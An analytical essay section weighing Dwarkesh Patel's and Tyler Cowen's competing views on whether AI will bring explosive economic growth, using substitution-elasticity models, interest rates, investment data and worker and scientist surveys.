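In April 2025 Patel asked Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu whether growth from AI would be the same in principle as China's. They had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel is an investor in it. Erdil thought the growth would be similar in some ways, but said that China had accumulated capital without a huge increase in its labour force, whereas AI would increase both. He put the elasticity of output at about 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%. On those figures, output rises by 23% if only capital doubles, 52% if only labour doubles, and 87% if both do. This is the best reply to Cowen's argument about diminishing returns that anyone has given on Patel's show, because Erdil accepts that returns diminish when only one input grows.

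### Reforms, Malthus and machines that build machines

Patel also saw a contradiction in progress studies, the field that Cowen and Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison had proposed and that had brought the Berkeley audience together. Its supporters expect large gains from modest reforms to institutions such as the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Patel asked how that could be true if ten billion extra brilliant and conscientious people would make almost no difference.

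Cowen answered that most inputs have diminishing returns, and named regulation and energy as limits. On that view, institutions are the bottleneck, so improving them helps a great deal and adding intelligence helps little. But he later told Patel that a modest number of people with some talent would work on science policy, get a third to a half of what they wanted and have a huge impact. If a few talented people can loosen this bottleneck, very many could probably loosen it further, unless politicians stopped listening.

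Near the end, Cowen said nobody had built a real model of why technology should now spread quickly. Patel answered that AIs can make more AIs. Cowen said the classical economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo had understood this two centuries ago, with humans in place of AI. In their account, people had children, and each extra worker added less because land and other inputs stayed scarce. Patel objected that the world now has billions more people and many more ideas. Cowen agreed that Malthus and Ricardo had been too pessimistic, but still thought they had understood something that people in the Bay Area had not.

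This is the weakest of his replies. Malthus and Ricardo were right that returns diminish, but they mispredicted the next two hundred years, largely because new ideas made land more productive faster than the population grew. Jones's model describes this process. Their reasoning still applies to AI wherever something stays scarce, such as chips, electricity or permission to build, so Patel has to explain where more of these will come from.

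Patel made this case in August 2025 on a podcast of the venture capital firm a16z, in *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025). CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on economic growth* quotes him as saying that growth has been slow because the human population can only grow slowly. He argued that AI makes capital and labour "functionally equivalent", since a robot factory can do useful work or build another robot factory. He expected "20% growth plus" once factories could multiply in this way.

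Binder (2026) goes further in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Both forecasts are for an economy in which robots can also do the physical work, so they are of little use for predicting growth before then.

### Patel's doubts about the AI of 2025

Patel believed in this future but was not optimistic about the models of the time. In a June essay, Patel (2025) argued that if progress stopped, they would not transform the economy more than the internet did. He blamed the slow uptake at large companies on the difficulty of getting humanlike work out of the models, not on "stodgy" managers. He had run into this difficulty himself while spending perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, and he thought the main reason was that the models did not learn on the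 job. He gave even odds that AI would learn office work as easily as a person by 2032.

Patel (2025) made the case more fully in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed why people are valuable. They pick up local details from a few comments and some experience, so nobody has to build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory.

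In a section headed "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities", Patel rejected the idea that AI was earning little because new technology spreads slowly. He argued that skilled immigrants find work quickly, an example he took from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. AI at their level would be easier to hire, because it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy a worker already known to be good. Companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on such AI. He concluded that they were spending far less because the models were far less capable than people.

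Patel and Cowen therefore agreed at the end of 2025 that AI would do little for growth in the near future, but they gave opposite reasons. Cowen thought the models were good but institutions were slow. The comparison with immigrants supports each of them in a different part of the economy. A programmer from abroad can be useful within weeks, but a foreign doctor in the United States may need years of exams and further training before treating patients, even if they are already good. Similar barriers exist in much of the half of the economy that Cowen considers slow.

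Patel still expected that within a decade or two there would be "billions of human-like intelligences on a server" that could share everything they learned. In the essay's subtitle, he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

Patel also softened his position on the importance of numbers in a June 2026 conversation with Trammell and Alex Imas. He said he found it hard to imagine a world with trillions of robots in which people spent less on robots than on human services, then explained why this reasoning was a fallacy. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet computing has taken a falling share of spending, because each extra transistor is worth less. Cowen makes the same point about abundant intelligence. Patel thought AI might be an exception, since a three-year-old Nvidia chip, the H100, cost more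 to rent than when it was new because smarter models had given it more valuable work to do.

### Superintelligence by 2030

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, if not further. But by November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. AI had gone from struggling with school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks the same strengths suit AI research, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and researchers can measure whether a new method works. He also cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of its own use of AI.

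Eleven months earlier, Patel had called this route "super implausible". He compared it to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume, because the million automated researchers who were supposed to discover humanlike learning would lack it themselves. The results in mathematics are a good reason to reconsider, since they show how far a machine can get without learning as people do, but they don't show that it can discover how to learn that way.

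Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a related objection to forecasts based on METR's findings. Faster AI research is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but expertise in everything else may depend on data that somebody has to collect in other fields. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil was not convinced that better AI could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of chips and data.

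Patel's new date is for superintelligence, but his forecast of 20% growth also depended on robots and factories that can build more of themselves. He does not think today's models are already the workforce he has in mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls them worse than humans at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor.

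## Three points of disagreement and the evidence on each

If AI can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit Patel's videos, Cowen's point about the slow half of the economy becomes relevant again. When AI is superb at some work and poor at the rest, total growth depends on how far people can substitute more of what AI helps produce for what it doesn't. Cowen also relies on market prices and expert forecasts. He and Patel give opposite explanations for AI's small effect on output so far.

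### Can AI do the work of the slow half?

Suppose an economy has two equal sectors. Sector A uses AI well, and sector B is the slow half. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, then

output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Both sectors start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If AI raises A tenfold while B stays at 1, output rises to 1.82. If A grows without limit, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and output approaches 2. Spread over 30 years, that doubling adds 2.3 percentage points a year to the growth there would have been without AI.

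That is far below 20%, so Cowen is right that AI confined to half of the economy cannot bring explosive growth. But it is more than four times his own estimate of half a percentage point a year. To add that little, AI could raise A by no more than 39% over the 30 years, or 1.1% a year. Cowen's figure therefore holds only if adoption is slow in the fast half too, although he told Patel that change there would come very quickly.

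If output in both sectors rises a hundredfold in 30 years, the economy grows about 17% a year. Growth of 20% a year would raise total output 237-fold over the same period, which would require B to grow nearly 120-fold even if A were unlimited. Patel is right only if AI transforms hospitals, schools and government offices almost as thoroughly as software.

These results depend heavily on the elasticity.

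| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output if only A grows | Growth a year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 7.2% |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Chad Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to tasks instead of sectors. Either people or machines can do each task, and every task is essential. Firms switch a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only after the switch, as machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950.

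They then ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by only 18%. That is close to the 19% that Cowen's half point adds up to after 35 years, so at that elasticity his guess is about right for an AI that does all cognitive work and nothing else. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

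Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. Cowen is more optimistic than this. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. By May 2026, in slides for a Stanford reunion, Jones had raised these last two figures to 7.3% and 13%, and he concluded that growth could indeed explode, but slowly.

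The faster simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is not yet on that path. The historical estimates also depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, the minimum rate at which machines have outpaced people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warn in the draft that its numbers may change, and they issued a newer version in November 2026.

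People who expect faster growth mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and therefore that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. A literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

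But even a small share of tasks left to humans would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks are running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines became infinitely good at all but 5% of tasks, output would rise 3.6-fold at the elasticity Jones and Tonetti use, or 20-fold at an elasticity of one half. Spread over 30 years, those increases average 4.4% and 10.5% a year. Growth could exceed 20% for a few years during that period, but it could not stay that high.

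Moll and Imas add that automation is only one of several conditions for double-digit growth. People must also keep spending heavily on what machines can make, someone must be able to buy all the output, and cyber incidents caused by AI must not destroy much of it.

This evidence strongly supports Cowen's case against 20% growth for as long as the slow half of the economy depends on people. It gives much less support to his half-point estimate, which requires a low elasticity or slow adoption almost everywhere. Historical estimates also can't show whether robots and AI will eventually do a nurse's job. The elasticity could also rise if an AI tutor became good enough to replace a school rather than help one, because families would then no longer need the slow sector to change.

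### What markets and forecasters expect

In Berkeley, Cowen appealed to real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Economists often write this as

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth of consumption

where ρ is how much people prefer to have things sooner and γ is how quickly extra spending loses its appeal as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% means a real rate of 3%. If people expected growth of 20%, the rate would be 21%. When Cowen spoke, the US government was paying a little under 2% after inflation on ten-year bonds.

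Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish had made the same argument at length in 2023. They pointed out that people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, so expecting either outcome should push interest rates up. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

This is good evidence against 20% growth within the life of the bonds, because anyone sure of it could borrow at a low fixed rate and repay out of a far larger income, but it doesn't show that growth will rise by half a percentage point. On the same assumptions, a rise in growth from 2% to 2.5% would move the real rate from 3% to 3.5%, a change that is easy to confuse with the effect of government borrowing. Ten-year rates also wouldn't reflect explosive growth that began in 2045. And people who expect everyone to be rich have less reason to take risks for more money, so those who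 believe in explosive growth may not bet enough to move the price.

In early 2026, Kevin Warsh, Donald Trump's nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, argued that an AI productivity boom would allow interest rate cuts. Economists polled by the *Financial Times* dismissed the idea, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. One possible reason is that, under the formula, faster expected growth raises the real rate.

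Share prices are no longer "startlingly normal". In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their value has more than tripled in those four years, while the rest of the market has risen by about half, or roughly 11% a year. Investors expect a few companies to make a lot of money from AI. It is harder to tell whether they expect the whole economy to take off, because very fast growth would raise both future profits and interest rates, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

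Investment plans are more revealing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that US data centres will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

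Suppose the owners of those data centres need to earn back a quarter of the cost each year, because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. They would need about $2.6 trillion a year, or nearly 8% of what American GDP might be in 2030 without AI. Cowen's extra half point of annual growth would add only about 3.5% to GDP in seven years. The comparison is rough, since some customers are abroad and others will pay for AI with money they save on wages. Still, these investors seem to be counting on more growth than Cowen expects, though far less than 20%.

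Growth forecasts vary more widely than investors' behaviour would suggest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points. At the other extreme, Moll and Imas quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll has publicly bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, a threshold so far above his own baseline of 4–5% that he could win easily even if that baseline is wrong.

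Korinek, Jones and their colleagues at Anthropic present scenarios rather than a single forecast. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the size of the US economy in each scenario, starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026.

| Scenario | GDP in January 2030 | Gain over no AI | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.56 trillion | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | 1.6% | 2.4% |
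| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | 32.4% | 9.4% |

Cowen's forecast is almost exactly the modest scenario, and Moll and Imas's baseline is close to the substantial one. The American public's expectations are also close to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults about AI's effects, and the median answers implied that AI would make GDP about 8% larger by 2030.

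The extreme scenario would also test Cowen's prediction of "a massive fight". Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in that scenario, and Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. If the economy grew by a third and workers as a group were no better off, many voters would have a reason to slow that growth.

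Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that AI insiders and economists stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground. It suggests that their starting beliefs differ more about the world than about AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of 2% growth needs a lot of evidence to expect 20%, while a person who has watched models go from school mathematics to famous open problems in two years may need strong evidence to expect an ordinary outcome.

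Cowen told Patel that he gets round this by trusting AI experts about AI and people who study diffusion about diffusion. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't obviously lead to his growth forecast, since Moll and Imas follow much the same rule and expect far more growth. The evidence from markets and experts together favours Cowen's view over Patel's for the next ten years. I would call it moderately strong if experts had a record of predicting breaks in the trend, but there have been so few breaks that they have hardly any such record. Cowen's forecast is towards the low end of the range that economists consider plausible.

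### Has AI added to output yet?

By the summer of 2026, most American workers still did not use AI regularly at work. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults and found that 55% of workers used it less than once a month or never. A third of workers said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

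Those answers imply that AI saves the average worker at least 57 minutes a week, or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week. If workers had turned all that time into extra output since ChatGPT's release, AI would already have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, slightly more than Cowen predicts. Official statistics don't show such a clear effect. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, or they may take it as leisure, as Cowen thinks.

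Four Federal Reserve economists reach a similar view of adoption from other evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI.

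Some economists are more hopeful. In February 2026 a Stanford AI expert argued that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that a "harvest phase" had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). This phase is part of a theory called the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major technology first spend time and money on training and reorganisation. Statisticians mostly do not count this work as output, so measured productivity can dip before it rises.

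One good year is not enough to confirm the theory. According to ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025), output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% afterwards, and nobody is entirely sure why it slowed. A rise of half a point, smaller than that 0.7-point fall, could also happen for unclear reasons. Furman sees signs of a gain from AI "if you squint" but calls them "debatable and not large".

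Spending on data centres adds to GDP while firms are building them, whether or not anyone later does useful work with the chips. Furman estimated its effect with the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment comes from abroad. When a company imports a $30,000 server, investment rises by $30,000 and net exports fall by the same amount, so GDP does not change.

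The rise in share prices has mattered more, because richer shareholders spend more. Together the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6%, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year since the boom began in mid-2024. This boost to growth would end once spending levelled off. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. The growth that Patel and Cowen have in mind is different, because it has to come from what AI does once it is in use.

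The boom has also created some bottlenecks. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that demand from AI firms has raised the prices of their inputs and that consumers now pay more for electronics as a result. Furman notes that private investment outside computing and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1%. For an AI workforce to grow many times over, chip factories and power stations have to grow with it, but so far AI firms have partly relied on outbidding other buyers for chips and power.

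The evidence clearly favours Cowen on the pace of change so far. It is only weak evidence against Patel's forecast, because he also expected little growth from models that cannot learn on the job. It also doesn't show whether the slow pace is due to weak models or slow institutions. Some workers save a day or more each week, which suggests that the models are already good enough for some jobs. But time savings rise with education and seniority, so these may be the jobs that suit today's models best.

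Science is a useful test case because researchers adopt AI eagerly and have more freedom than most people to change how they work. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists and studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week, which they mostly put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is like having 18% more research time. In Jones's population model, 18% more research effort would raise the growth rate of ideas from 1.5% to about 1.8% at first, and the gain would then fade.

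Even this assumes that the extra hours are as useful as the others, and they may not be. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made analysis and coding faster, so the delays moved to physical experiments and checking results, including the AI's own. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of ChatGPT users, provides similar evidence. It found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages, though 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

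Google and OpenAI both sell AI to scientists, and the time savings are the scientists' own estimates, but neither company has an obvious reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks. This is some of the best direct evidence for Cowen's general argument, because the delays occur among scientists who are enthusiastic about AI rather than in a committee at a mid-tier university. Patel could fairly reply that he would add workers to laboratories that lack people to run experiments. But this would require AI that can run experiments, and most of the AI these scientists have helps them think of more experiments.
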